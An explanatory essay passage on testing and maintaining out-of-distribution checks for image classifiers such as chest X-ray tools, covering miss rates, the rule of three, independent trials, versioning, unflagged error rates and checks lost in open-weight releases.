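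The out-of-scope data should contain the problems that will occur in use. In *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), a chest X-ray classifier labels a picture of a knee as lung disease. The paper tested detectors on three realistic sets of unsuitable images and found that good results on standard benchmarks mostly didn't carry over to them. A detector that catches knees may still miss infants' chest X-rays, which are much more like the training images.

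Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019) came closer to the infant problem in *Chester*, which describes a free chest X-ray tool that rejects images too unlike its training data. The researchers set aside 5,232 children's X-rays until they had trained all their models. The tool's detector tended to flag these images, and stricter cut-offs made the classifier more accurate on the images that remained, but left fewer to classify. However, the training images came from the United States and the children's from Guangzhou in China, so the detector may have reacted to the equipment rather than the patients' age. A better test would compare adults and children scanned on the same machines.

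The developer should publish both rates for each kind of problem, because either one alone can mislead. In the runway experiment, a check on image properties such as brightness stopped every error on pictures with one kind of blur because it rejected all of those pictures. It caught about 15% of the errors on pictures with another kind of blur.

Each rate also needs a margin of uncertainty. If a check's true miss rate for unsuitable inputs is *m*, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/n (the rule of three). A check that misses none of 100 infants could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, which would mean nine missed scans at the hospital with 300 infants' scans a year. To bring the possible miss rate down to 1%, the developer needs 300 infants without a miss. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned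 by a hybrid AI tool* reports correct labels for all 113 chest cases, but the true error rate could still be about 2.7%.

For trials to be independent, they usually have to come from different patients. A hundred scans of 20 infants provide less evidence than one scan each of 100 infants. Jöckel and colleagues calibrated their wrapper on over two million blood cells from only 33 people, and suggest this may be why some of its uncertainty ranges were too narrow.

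For the age rule, a useful published result might read, "The check flagged all 300 children's scans that had a recorded age, so its true miss rate is probably below 1%. It also flagged 2 of 3,000 adults' scans. It cannot assess scans without a recorded age."

### Running and maintaining a check

Unlike an age rule, image checks can need a lot of computing power. Selby and colleagues' full pipeline took about 17 seconds per image with 100 processors and a graphics card. That is acceptable for cleaning up a research dataset, but a small hospital would need a check that uses much less computing power. Checks that compare images also need reference data, which the developer may not be allowed to share.

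Some checks need personal data that the tool doesn't otherwise use. A hospital can reveal less about the patient by sending the tool "19 or older: yes" instead of a date of birth. Chester runs both its detector and its classifier in the user's web browser, so the patient's image never leaves the computer.

A check can also go out of date. If the developer retrains the classifier on children's scans, the old age rule will withhold good answers. Retraining also changes the network's features, so a distance threshold set for the old version may be useless for the new one. The developer should link each check to a model version and repeat the tests before every release. Hospitals can keep a test scan labelled as a two-year-old's and run it after each update to check that the warning still appears.

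### When no flag appears

The runway experiment shows that treating the absence of a warning as approval can be misleading. The system made mistakes on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The researchers combined three checks, on the aircraft's position and angle, the image's properties and the model's internal activity. Together these caught about half of the mistakes, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the system had handled correctly. Because the checks removed so many correctly handled images, the system was still wrong on about 18% of those that passed, and a pilot who saw no warning would have had almost as much reason for doubt as one with no checks.

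Developers should publish the error rate among unflagged answers as well as the catch rate. According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report only whether an input violates a condition, not the probability of failure. The display can at least distinguish a passed check from one that never ran, for example with "Age: adult. Exposure: adequate. Scanner type: not checked."

### Checks in openly released models

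A developer who runs a model on its own servers can apply a check before every answer. Once it releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the check. Chester's detector, for example, is a separate network from its classifier, so a developer could accidentally copy the classifier without the detector. Someone who retrains the model on new data may keep the check but make its threshold meaningless.

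Licences give little protection. Chae and colleagues examined 500 popular open-weight models and found that 61% had permissive licences, which grant broad rights to modify and redistribute a model. Only 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy, and such policies are hard to enforce unless they are part of the licence.

Developers can reduce the risk that someone removes the check by accident if they include it in the standard installation and store the limits in a machine-readable card beside the weights. A company that finds the check inconvenient can still remove it deliberately, so a hospital that buys a product built on an open model should run its own test, using a scan of a two-year-old, before relying on any check the original developer described.
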